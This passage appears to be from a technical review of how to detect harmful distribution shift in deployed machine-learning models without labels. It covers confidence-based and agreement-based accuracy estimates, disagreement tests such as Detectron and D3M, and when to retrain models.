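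Even knowing that a shift is a covariate shift may not be enough to estimate accuracy without labels. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied the related problem of learning a classifier for new data without new labels. They proved that success is not guaranteed under covariate shift with only one of two further assumptions: that the old and new input distributions are similar, or that some classifier has low error on both the old and the new data. They also found pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and badly worsens it on the other. One difficulty, which also limits WATCH, is that the new data may contain kinds of input that the old data lack.

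### Average confidence

The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, where confidence is the probability the model gives to the class it predicts. If the average over 1,000 new photos is 84%, the estimated accuracy is 84%. This assumes the model is calibrated on the new data.

A model that is well calibrated on old data is often miscalibrated on new data. The fever model from the clinic with the Fahrenheit thermometers is an extreme case. Its average confidence on the new readings is almost 100%, but its accuracy is 5%.

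A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's class scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The developer chooses the constant on labelled data from the training distribution, so it can't correct for overconfidence that appears only after a shift. Another correction takes the old accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence. If a model was 90% accurate with an average confidence of 95%, and its average confidence drops to 84% on new data, the estimated accuracy is 90% − 11% = 79%. This works if the model is as overconfident on new data as it was on old data.

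*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that the error of average confidence as an accuracy estimate generally grew with a measure of shift in the detectors' predicted labels. The error of an alternative based on optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement, did not grow with this shift and was mostly below 10 percentage points. This method uses the label proportions of the training data as its reference, so its estimates would presumably be wrong if the true proportions changed.

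### Average Thresholded Confidence

Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy by counting confident predictions instead of averaging the confidence. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), first sets a confidence threshold using labelled data from the training distribution. If the model is 90% accurate on these data, the threshold is set so that 10% of the cases fall below it. If 23% of the new inputs then fall below the same threshold, the predicted accuracy is 77%.

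With s(x) for the confidence score and t for the threshold, the two steps are

share of old cases with s(x) < t = error rate on old cases

estimated error rate on new cases = share of new cases with s(x) < t

The score can be the highest class probability or the negative entropy, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few classes. The method only assumes that the number of cases below the threshold still equals the number of errors after the shift, even if they aren't the same cases.

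The table shows how far on average, in percentage points, each estimate was from the true accuracy on four WILDS datasets. All three methods used temperature scaling, and ATC used the highest class probability.

| Dataset | Average confidence | Fall in confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| RxRx1 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Amazon | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| CivilComments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |

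These 2022 results come from small models. ATC was the most accurate of the three on every dataset, but an average error of 7 points is too large for an operator whose tolerance is 5. It could hide a harmful shift or trigger an alarm over a benign one.

ATC's estimates were much worse when classes included subtypes that were absent from training, such as new breeds in the class "dog". On a dataset of 26 broad classes of non-living things, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 10 percentage points with familiar subtypes and 20 with new ones. The other methods were off by about 30 points on the new subtypes.

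Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which one feature determines the label and another is only correlated with it. A classifier that relies partly on the second feature becomes less accurate when that correlation weakens. They prove that ATC correctly estimates this drop in accuracy. But if the range of the first feature shrinks, so that more cases lie close to the boundary between the classes, ATC overestimates accuracy.

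### Accuracy and agreement on a line

Another approach compares many models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained thousands of models and drew a scatter plot for each shift, with a point for each model. The horizontal axis shows accuracy on the training distribution and the vertical axis accuracy on the shifted data. Both axes use the probit scale Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For many shifts, the points lie close to a straight line:

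Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

On FMoW, a line relating models' accuracy on the old data to their accuracy on the new data explains 98% of the variation between models (R² = 0.98). The pattern holds for older methods such as nearest neighbours as well as for neural networks, and more training data or longer training moves a model along the line. An operator who knew the line's slope and intercept could calculate a model's new accuracy from its old one, but fitting the line requires labels from the new data.

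In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed how to fit the line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the shifted data without labels for the shifted data. They plotted how often pairs of models give the same prediction on each dataset, which can be measured without labels. When the models' accuracies lie on a line, so do the pairs' agreement rates, and for neural networks the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept. The operator can therefore fit a line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate accuracy.

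On FMoW, the agreement line has a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. For a model with 60% accuracy on the training distribution, Φ⁻¹(0.60) is 0.253, and the line gives 0.954 × 0.253 − 0.121 = 0.121, or 54.8% accuracy on the shifted distribution. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 53.1%. A refined version of the method also uses how often the model agrees with each of the others.

The table gives the average errors, in percentage points, of the refined version, ATC and average confidence. CIFAR-10.1 is a new test set that researchers collected to resemble the original CIFAR-10 photos.

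| Dataset | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement | Agreement line | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| FMoW | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |

On Camelyon17, the tumour slides, accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the new hospital hardly form a line. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Agreement between models was just as scattered, so an operator can see from unlabelled data that the points don't form a line and that the estimate deserves little trust. ATC and average confidence don't provide this check.

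Miller and colleagues partly explain why some shifts produce a line. They prove that linear classifiers will fall close to a line if each class forms a round cloud in many dimensions and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction and changes their size. If the shift changes the shape of the clouds, the line can break down. They tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 photos. Noise that varied in the same way as the photos gave an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.44 for noise that was independent from pixel to pixel. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can even reverse the slope, so that models that are more accurate on the old data are less accurate on the new data.

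The agreement method needs several models, which most operators don't have. Baek and colleagues found that snapshots saved during a single training run can replace them, though the estimates are less accurate. On CIFAR-10.1, the average error rose from 1.1 to 2.2 points.

### Feeding predicted errors to a sequential test

None of these estimates includes a rule for when to raise an alarm. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential risk test, which needs labels, to work without them. It trains a second model to predict the deployed model's error on each input. Predicting the error can be easier than predicting the label, for example if the deployed model fails mostly on one group of patients.

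Predicted errors are usually poor substitutes for real ones. In most of the experiments, the error predictor explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, so Amoukou and colleagues use it only to separate cases that probably have large errors from the rest. They use labelled data to choose the cut-offs that catch the most large errors while keeping wrongly flagged cases to at most 20% of all flagged cases.

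Suppose 200 of 1,000 labelled cases have large errors, and the predictor flags 180 cases, 144 of them correctly. The other 36 are false flags, which make up 3.6% of all cases. After deployment, the share of flagged cases rises from 18% to 30%. If false flags are still at most 3.6% of cases, at least 26.4% of cases have large errors, up from 20%. The monitor then applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule to these shares, with margins for chance.

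The false-alarm guarantee depends on false flags not becoming more common. This assumption held for about half of the shifts in the experiments. In the other half, the share of false flags typically rose by less than one percentage point.

This version of the test reacts slowly because it ignores the large errors that the predictor misses. In the example, it could not raise an alarm until the flagged share passed 23.6%. Amoukou and colleagues prefer to compare the result with the 14.4% of labelled cases that the predictor flagged correctly, so that any reliable rise in the flagged share above 18% raises an alarm. The guarantee then covers only the large errors that the predictor can recognise. If these become more common while other large errors become rarer, the monitor can raise an alarm even though the total share of large errors has not grown.

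On artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, this more sensitive test detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The direct method, which feeds the predicted errors straight into the original test, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. In a more realistic experiment, Amoukou and colleagues trained an income model for each US state on 2014 census data and applied it to other states and later years. Only 2% of the sensitive test's alarms were false, but it detected only 48% of the harmful shifts. The direct method detected 1%.

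### Foundation models as a second opinion

Most label-free estimates draw only on the deployed model or on models trained on the same data, which may share its mistakes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, bring in a large pretrained model such as CLIP. Their method, FRAP, works in four steps:

1. It rescales CLIP's probabilities to match the deployed model's on the new photos as closely as possible, because CLIP's raw probabilities are almost equal for all classes.
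2. It averages the two models' probabilities for each photo, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. It scores the photo by multiplying this average with the deployed model's probability for each class and adding up the results.
4. It sets a threshold on the scores in the same way as ATC.

Suppose the deployed model gives a photo an 80% chance of showing a cat and a 20% chance of showing a dog. The score is 0.65 if CLIP gives 70% to the cat and 0.54 if it gives 70% to the dog. The lower score makes the photo more likely to count as an error.

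Across 18 groups of tests, FRAP's average error with CLIP was 6.5 percentage points, compared with about 8.5 for ATC and 6.7 for COTT, a method that combines optimal transport with a threshold. FRAP's lead comes entirely from the small photos of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Over the other 14 groups, its average error was 6.9 points, compared with 5.2 for COTT and 6.6 for the entropy version of ATC. On the satellite images of FMoW, ATC's error was 2.3 points and FRAP's was 3.4.

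When Li and colleagues also replaced CLIP with random predictions, the average error rose to 8.1 points, still slightly lower than ATC's. Some of the improvement over ATC may therefore have little to do with CLIP's ability to classify the photos. The method assumes covariate shift, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its success depends on how well the pretrained model performs on the new data.

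### Separating population change from broken pipelines

The inputs a model receives can change because the world has changed or because the software that prepares them has broken. Leest and colleagues illustrate the difference with a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Customers who listen less are more likely to cancel. If the service fails to match some customers with their listening records and fills in zeros, their recorded listening also falls, but they are no more likely to cancel than before.

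Importance weighting treats every change as a change in the population. It gives extra weight to old customers who really had stopped listening, many of whom cancelled. Estimates based on optimal transport can instead assume that the recorded inputs have changed but the customers' labels have not. Leest and colleagues ran an experiment that measured the error in the estimated F1 score on a scale from 0 to 1. When customers really listened less, importance weighting was off by 0.01 and optimal transport by 0.41. When the records failed to match, importance weighting was off by 0.16 and optimal transport by 0.05. Assuming unchanged performance in that second case gave an error of 0.09, so importance weighting was worse than no correction.

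Counterfactual model testing reproduces pipeline faults and changes in the mix of customers on old data with known labels. The operator first uses records from the data pipeline, such as whether a match succeeded, to find out which steps have changed. If matching now fails for 30% more customers, the program blanks the fields that a failed match would leave empty for 30% of the old customers whose match had succeeded. It then reweights the old customers to resemble the new ones, using only fields that the fault did not affect, runs the model on the altered data, and scores the predictions. Repeating the test without one of the faults estimates how much fixing it would help.

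Leest and colleagues tested the combined method on real datasets with simulated faults. For customer cancellations with missing data, its average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. The combined method was usually the best, but assuming no change was slightly better for estimating F1 on loan defaults with missing data.

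They also simulated 12 weeks of monitoring in which several faults overlapped and labels took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, matching failed for many customers, but repairing it would have helped little. A changed table of payment types did more damage. In week 9, the test correctly identified fixing an error in currency units as the most valuable repair. Without the reweighting, the same repair appeared slightly harmful. A monitor that ranked faults by how much they changed the data could have sent engineers to the wrong fault.

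The method needs pipeline records that many systems may not keep. The experiments also assumed that the operator had identified the faults correctly. When four faults occurred together, the estimates were less accurate if the operator had identified fewer of them.

### What happens under concept shift

None of the methods that use only old data and new inputs can detect a pure concept shift. Suppose the property-news classifier is right about 90% of articles until its reader buys a flat, which flips every label. Accuracy falls to 10%, but the articles are the same, so the model's confidence doesn't change and ATC still predicts 90%. An error predictor flags as many articles as before, and a pretrained model used as a second opinion makes the same predictions. Every pair of models also agrees exactly as often as before, so the points in the agreement method form a perfect line and its reliability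 check passes even though the accuracy estimate is wrong.

If the inputs change along with the concept, the estimates may change by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction. In week 8 of the simulated monitoring by Leest and colleagues, the cancellation rate nearly doubled and the model's performance dropped sharply. None of the simulated faults caused the drop, and counterfactual testing missed it. The method's reweighting assumes that customers who are similar in the unaffected fields still behave similarly.

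Concept shifts caused by broken pipelines are the exception, because their effect on accuracy can be estimated without labels. When the software records zeros for active customers, a zero no longer means what it did, so the relation between the recorded inputs and the labels changes. Counterfactual testing can estimate the resulting loss of accuracy because the pipeline's records contain information that the inputs do not. No such records exist when the shift happens because customers change their minds.

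Measuring a concept shift directly takes new labels. The estimator in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), for example, compares labelled examples from both distributions. A small number of labels can be enough to check an accuracy estimate. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, a random sample of 100 labelled cases estimates it with an average error of about 3.7 percentage points, whatever the type of shift. On Camelyon17, the best label-free method in Baek and colleagues' comparison had an average error of 5.5 points.

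## Using disagreement between models to detect harmful shift

Baek and colleagues measured how often separately trained models agree. A monitor can also train models to disagree and measure how much they do. Suppose a clinic's model has learned from patients aged 20 to 60 that the risk of a disease rises with age. One model that fits these patients might predict that the risk keeps rising after 60, and another that it levels off. The two are equally accurate on the training data but contradict each other about many patients aged 85. For patients aged 40, a model can't contradict the deployed one much without getting training cases wrong. If models that agree on familiar data can disagree on new data, the training data did not determine the right predictions for the new data.

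This approach takes account of what the deployed model has learned. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, trained a small network on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees. Its accuracy was nearly the same at every angle they tested between −5 and 85 degrees. A two-sample test with enough images would flag a batch of digits rotated by 30 degrees, even though the shift doesn't harm this network's accuracy. It should be hard to get networks to disagree about such digits if they have all learned to handle rotation.

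### Detectron

Detectron, a method by Ginsberg and colleagues, requires the deployed model f, its labelled training data P and an unlabelled batch Q of new inputs.

1. It trains a new model g to reproduce the labels in P and contradict f on Q. If f is a neural network, g starts as a copy of it.
2. It sets aside the inputs on which g contradicts f and trains another model on the rest of the batch, up to five models in all.
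3. It calculates the disagreement rate, the share of the batch on which at least one new model contradicts f.
4. It does the same for 100 batches of held-out familiar data, each as large as Q. It raises an alarm if the rate for Q is higher than 95% of the familiar rates.

Each new model minimises

L = (1/(|P| + |Q|)) (Σ_P ℓ(g(x), y) + λ Σ_Q ℓ̃(g(x), f(x)))

Here ℓ is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is small when g gives the correct label a high probability. The disagreement loss ℓ̃ is small when g spreads its probability over the classes that f did not choose. With two classes, this means training g on the opposite of f's prediction. The weight λ is 1/(|Q| + 1), so in a batch of 50, contradicting f on every input counts for less than getting one more training label right.

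The familiar batches are essential because a flexible network can memorise 50 images and disagree with f on all of them, even if the data hasn't shifted. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained for too long on CIFAR-10 photos, the disagreement rate approached 100% on both familiar and new images. Detectron therefore stops training a model if its accuracy on familiar validation data drops by more than five percentage points.

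A second version averages the class probabilities of f and the new models for each input, and uses a KS test to compare the entropy of these averages between new and familiar data. Entropy is high when the models favour different classes, and it contains more information than a count of contradictions. But the count is easier to interpret, because the inputs that the new models contradict first tend to be those that f gets wrong. An operator could have a person check these inputs.

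The test also depends on how flexible the models are. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with two classes separated by a quadratic curve. Straight-line classifiers that fit the training data agreed on all the new points, so Detectron would miss a harmful shift there. Quadratic classifiers disagreed only about distant points. More flexible ones also disagreed about nearby points, which could cause alarms over shifts that the deployed model handles well.

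### An upper bound on the error rate

Detectron decides only whether to raise an alarm. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a disagreeing model, which they call a critic, to calculate how high the deployed model's error rate could be. Let ε_old(h,h′) and ε_new(h,h′) be the disagreement rates of models h and h′ on old and new data. Their disagreement discrepancy is

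Δ(h,h′) = ε_new(h,h′) − ε_old(h,h′)

Let y* be the function that gives each input its true label. A model's disagreement rate with y* is its error rate, so

ε_new(h) = ε_old(h) + Δ(h,y*)

The last term is unknown without new labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a critic h′ trained to make the discrepancy as large as possible. If Δ(h,h′) is at least as large as Δ(h,y*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

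ε_new(h) ≤ ε̂_old(h) + Δ̂(h,h′) + √((n_old + 4n_new) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_old n_new))

The hats mark values measured on samples of n_old and n_new inputs. Suppose a model is wrong on 8% of old inputs, and the critic contradicts it on 3% of old inputs and 22% of new ones, a discrepancy of 19 points. With 5,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 1%, the margin for chance is 4.8 points, so the error rate on new data is at most about 32%.

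The argument for the assumption is that the critic's labels are chosen to make the model look as bad as possible, while the true labels are not. But Rosenfeld and Garg have to restrict the critic to linear classifiers built on the network's features or class scores, because an unrestricted critic could disagree with the model on almost every new input, which would make the bound useless. The bound can fail if the true labels follow a rule that no linear critic can match.

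Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 collections of images. With critics built on class scores, the bound held for 99% of shifts and differed from the true error rate by 15 percentage points on average. ATC's estimates were closer, differing by 7 points on average, but they were too low for 70% of shifts. An operator with a tolerance of 5 points could rarely use the bound to rule out harm, because it is usually too high.

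These figures exclude networks trained to make old and new data look alike, for which the bound held for only 75% of shifts. Such training makes it hard for a critic to treat the two kinds of data differently, even if the true labeling differs between them.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that with more than two classes, minimising either method's training loss can fail to produce the largest possible disagreement, even with unlimited data. Detectron's loss, for example, is lowest when a model spreads its probability evenly over every class that f did not choose, but choosing any one of those classes is enough to disagree with f. The replacement they propose, −log(1 − p), penalises only p, the probability the model gives to f's class.

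On heart disease data with five levels of severity, the new loss raised Detectron's AUC from 0.82 to 0.91 with batches of 10 patients. In the image experiments, the new loss found a larger discrepancy than the loss of Rosenfeld and Garg in almost 80% of cases, so some of the original bounds were probably too low. With either loss, the bound failed more often than its guarantee allows when δ was small.

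A critic can also make the bound too high by contradicting the model on new inputs that closely resemble old ones. *ODD* (2025) discourages such contradictions, and this tightened the bound in simulations where the old and new data overlapped.

### The three stages of D3M

Detectron trains new models for every batch. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, replace this training with random draws. Their method, D3M, has three stages:

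1. **Train.** The developer gives the network a Bayesian last layer. An ordinary last layer returns one score for each class, whereas this one returns a bell curve of plausible scores. The deployed model predicts the class with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** The program takes a batch of held-out familiar inputs. For each input, it draws scores from the bell curves, turns them into probabilities and draws a label. It does this 5,000 times and records the highest disagreement rate between a set of drawn labels and the deployed model's predictions. Repeating the process for 1,000 batches gives a reference set of maximum disagreement rates.
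3. **Deploy.** The program calculates the same maximum for a batch of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the result reaches the 1 − α quantile of the reference set, where α is the chosen false-alarm rate.

For a batch of m inputs, with ȳ_i for the deployed prediction and ŷ_i^(k) for the label in draw k, the maximum disagreement rate is

φ = max_k (1/m) Σ_i 1[ŷ_i^(k) ≠ ȳ_i]

The term in the sum is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match.

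Suppose a drawn label contradicts the deployed prediction 5% of the time for familiar patients. In a batch of 20, the average draw contains one contradiction, but the highest number in 5,000 draws is usually six, which makes φ 30%. The 90th percentile of the reference set is seven contradictions, or 35%. If the chance of a contradiction rises to 15% for new patients, the highest number is usually nine or ten, so φ is 45% or 50% and the monitor raises an alarm. About 16% of familiar batches also reach 35%, more than the intended 10%, because φ can only change in steps of five percentage points.

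D3M draws the labels for different inputs independently, so φ depends only on how uncertain the last layer is about each input. If the network is confidently wrong about the new data, D3M may not detect the shift.

### Detection rates on small batches

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with earlier methods on three shifts: tumour slides from a new hospital in Camelyon17, the new photos of CIFAR-10.1, and heart disease patients from other countries. The table shows the percentage of shifted batches that each method detected when batches had 10, 20 or 50 inputs. They did not include the entropy version of Detectron, so its figures come from Ginsberg and colleagues.

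| Method | Camelyon17 | CIFAR-10.1 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 16 / 38 / 87 | 7 / 5 / 12 | 13 / 22 / 46 |
| Domain classifier | 11 / 59 / 59 | 3 / 4 / 4 | 15 / 51 / 98 |
| MMD with a trained kernel | 42 / 62 / 69 | 24 / 10 / 5 | 9 / 12 / 27 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 97 / 100 / 96 | 37 / 54 / 83 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 97 / 100 / 100 | 35 / 56 / 92 | 45 / 88 / 100 |
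| D3M | 89 / 93 / 99 | 40 / 45 / 74 | 38 / 25 / 69 |

On Camelyon17, Detectron and D3M detected most shifts from 10 images, while black-box shift detection, which tests the model's outputs, needed 50 to detect 87% of them. The advantage matters most when data are scarce. A laboratory that scans thousands of slide patches a day could use the simpler black-box test with little delay.

D3M's results on heart disease were weaker. Across ten training runs, the standard deviation of its detection rate was 19 to 33 percentage points, depending on the batch size. Its average detection rate rose to 93% with batches of 100 patients and 99% with batches of 200.

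The comparison is probably biased in favour of D3M. Nguyen and colleagues report a 10% significance level for all methods, but their figures for the earlier methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 5%, so D3M may have been allowed twice the rate of false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues also chose settings that gave D3M high detection rates, and counted only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data. An operator can check the false-alarm rate before launch, but can't choose settings based on detection rates for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

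All three shifts tested by Ginsberg and colleagues are harmful. Accuracy fell from 93% to 81% on Camelyon17 and from 87% to 77% on CIFAR-10.1, and the AUC of the boosted trees for heart disease fell from 0.88 to 0.70. High detection rates on these datasets therefore do not show that a method would raise no alarm during a benign shift.

### Hospital deaths over time and across ages

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a benign shift, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. They trained a model on older records to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance barely changed, even though the death rate rose from 3.5% in late 2019 to 4.5% in early 2020. With batches of 200 patients and a 5% significance level, D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods.

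To test a harmful shift, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85. Its performance dropped clearly as that share rose, and D3M detected the shift about as well as the best of the other methods. This was an easy test, because a chart of patients' ages would have revealed the same change. D3M's low number of alarms over time is better evidence that it can distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, although that evidence comes from one prediction task.

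### Computing costs and access to training data

Detectron needs the training data for as long as the model is in use, and privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping that data. It also has to train up to five models for every batch, although the operator can run the 100 calibration rounds in advance. Training is quick for simple models such as the boosted trees for heart disease, which took less than five seconds.

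D3M needs no training data after launch and only has to run the network and draw labels. The developer has more work to do before launch, because the network needs a Bayesian last layer and D3M is sensitive to its settings. A hospital that ran D3M every week at a 10% significance level should expect about five false alarms a year.

Other researchers are trying to make disagreement tests more efficient or extend them to new kinds of model. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (Saragih, Cao and Balaji, 2025) uses a generative model to produce neural network weights and applies it to detecting harmful covariate shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) introduces a monitor for pretrained networks that make predictions from a table of labelled examples. The monitor fine-tunes the network to change its predictions on new rows, then measures how well the network still fits familiar rows. Under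 a severe shift, the network can change its predictions on the new rows with less damage to its fit on the familiar ones.

### When disagreement is a poor guide to error

Disagreement shows that the training data allow more than one answer, but the deployed model's answer may still be right. In the clinic example, the risk of disease may keep rising after 60, as the deployed model predicts. A model that predicts a plateau would disagree with it, so the monitor could raise an alarm over a benign shift.

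A harmful shift can also go undetected if models that fit the training data about equally well already disagree a lot on familiar inputs. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when the maximum disagreement is no higher on new data than on familiar data, an idealised version of D3M has little power to detect the shift, however many new inputs it receives. A more accurate deployed model reduces this risk, because fewer other models can match its accuracy on familiar data while contradicting it.

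These methods, like the accuracy estimates, cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as the news reader's switch from property to holidays. Detectron and D3M find no more disagreement than before. The bound by Rosenfeld and Garg stays at about the old error rate plus the margin for chance, because no critic can disagree with the classifier more on the new articles than on the old ones.

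## Updating the model after a shift

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. If a pipeline fault has corrupted the inputs, engineers should repair the pipeline, because a model retrained on corrupted records will make errors again once the fault is fixed. If only the label proportions have changed (label shift), recalibration may be enough. To get the new odds that a case belongs to a class, multiply the model's old odds by the factor by which the class's overall odds have changed. Suppose a class grows from 25% to 75% of cases. Its overall odds rise from 1:3 to 3:1, a factor of 9, so a case with a predicted probability of 20% (odds of 1:4) now has odds of 9:4, or 69%.

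If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, the operator needs new labels and a retrained model. Until the labels arrive, the operator can return to an earlier version, withdraw the model and have people make the decisions, or adapt the current model on unlabelled inputs. Adaptation can help with some covariate shifts, but not with a pure concept shift.

### When retraining is worth the cost

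Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up the costs of errors and retraining:

C = eN(αr + Σ_t p_t), where α = c/(eN)

Here N is the number of predictions per period, e the cost of an error, c the cost of retraining, r the number of times the operator retrains, and p_t the error rate in period t. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions a week, each error costs $1, and retraining costs $2,000. Then α = c/(Ne) = 0.2, and retraining pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by 2 percentage points for more than ten weeks.

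A shift detector triggers retraining regardless of these costs. On electricity price data, ADWIN triggered one retraining on average. The lowest-cost schedule, chosen with perfect foresight, had no retrainings when α was 0.9 and between five and six when α was 0.1. Regol and colleagues instead forecast the error rates of current and future models from the records of past ones, and retrain if that lowers a cautious estimate of the total cost. Their method's total cost was 18% below ADWIN's when the cost of retraining was high and 9% below when it was low. The method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets, though the margin on one of the six was negligible.

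Even a real change in the data may not justify retraining. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives the example of a house-price model whose users ask about mansions. If only the prices of studio flats have changed, retraining will hardly improve the model's answers.

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compares retraining policies on simulated streams of 10,000 cases with a concept shift halfway through. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and the old model stayed in use until the new one was ready. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions after the shift.

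| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error rate above a threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never retrain | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The fixed schedule was best for abrupt and gradual drift. The threshold rule scored higher under recurring drift, but the difference was not statistically significant. The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on network-intrusion and loan data.

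The threshold rule did badly because it used up its budget on false alarms. It retrained when the error rate over the last 200 predictions passed 27%, compared with a normal rate of 23.8%. Over 200 predictions, chance alone gives the error rate a standard deviation of 3 points, so the threshold was only about one standard deviation above normal. When retraining was quick, the rule used its whole budget before the drift, and its accuracy after abrupt drift was 49.3%. When retraining took 520 steps, the rule could not respond to every false alarm, and that accuracy rose to 71.7%, about the same as the schedule's. A minimum gap between retrainings might therefore have fixed most of the problem.

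ADWIN had the opposite problem and used only 30% of its budget under gradual drift. Delays can also disrupt a schedule. If retraining takes 520 steps but is scheduled every 500, the system skips every second scheduled run.

When the model also made a small update after every labelled case, accuracy was about 77% under every retraining policy, including never retraining. But Dasari used a simple linear model and assumed that labels arrive immediately, which is unrealistic for loans and fraud.

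Other comparisons gave more mixed results. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested a monitored retraining loop on 60 streams for each of three kinds of drift. The loop cost more than periodic retraining for two kinds and less for the third. On streams without drift, the loop never retrained, while the periodic schedule retrained three times. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), retraining only after alarms gave accuracy comparable to retraining at every interval, and both generally beat a fixed model.

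### Catastrophic forgetting

Retraining a large network from scratch on all the data takes a lot of computation, so developers often continue from the existing weights. Training on new data alone can overwrite weights that the model needs for the old task. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes this loss as abrupt. One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. It works well but requires the developer to keep old data, which privacy rules or storage costs may prevent.

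Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights. After learning task A, the network trains on task B by minimising

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_{A,i})²

L_B is the loss on the new task, θ_i is a weight, and θ*_{A,i} is its value after task A. The constant λ sets how much the old task matters. F_i, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, approximates how sharply the old loss curves around the weight's old value, so the penalty is stronger for weights that matter more to the old task. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 from its old value adds 1.25 to the loss if F_i is 10, but only 0.0125 if F_i is 0.1.

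The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The probability distribution over the weights after task A becomes the prior for task B, and EWC approximates it with a normal distribution centered on each old weight. Once the program has computed F, it no longer needs the old data.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced forgetting but prevented the network from learning the new task properly. EWC reduced forgetting while still letting the network learn the new task. In a 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, EWC also greatly reduced forgetting but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

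Remembering old data is not always useful after a shift. If a concept shift has made old labels wrong, replay trains the model on outdated answers and EWC makes them harder to unlearn. EWC also gave no consistent gain in *Wild-Time*, which scores models only on future data.

### Continued training of large models

*TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) tested replay by updating CLIP models in seven yearly steps, using up to 12.7 billion captioned images from 2014 to 2022. The table gives results for the second largest of the three versions of the dataset. The retrieval scores show how often a model correctly matched images and captions, averaged over its seven yearly versions.

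| Training method | Relative computation | ImageNet accuracy | Retrieval, past years | Retrieval, current year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 1 | 44.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| Replay of a limited sample | 1 | 47.7 | 60.9 | 58.2 |
| Replay of all old data | 1 | 48.9 | 62.1 | 57.3 |
| Replay of all old data, longer training | 1.5 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 57.8 |
| From scratch every year | 4 | 53.6 | 64.3 | 58.6 |

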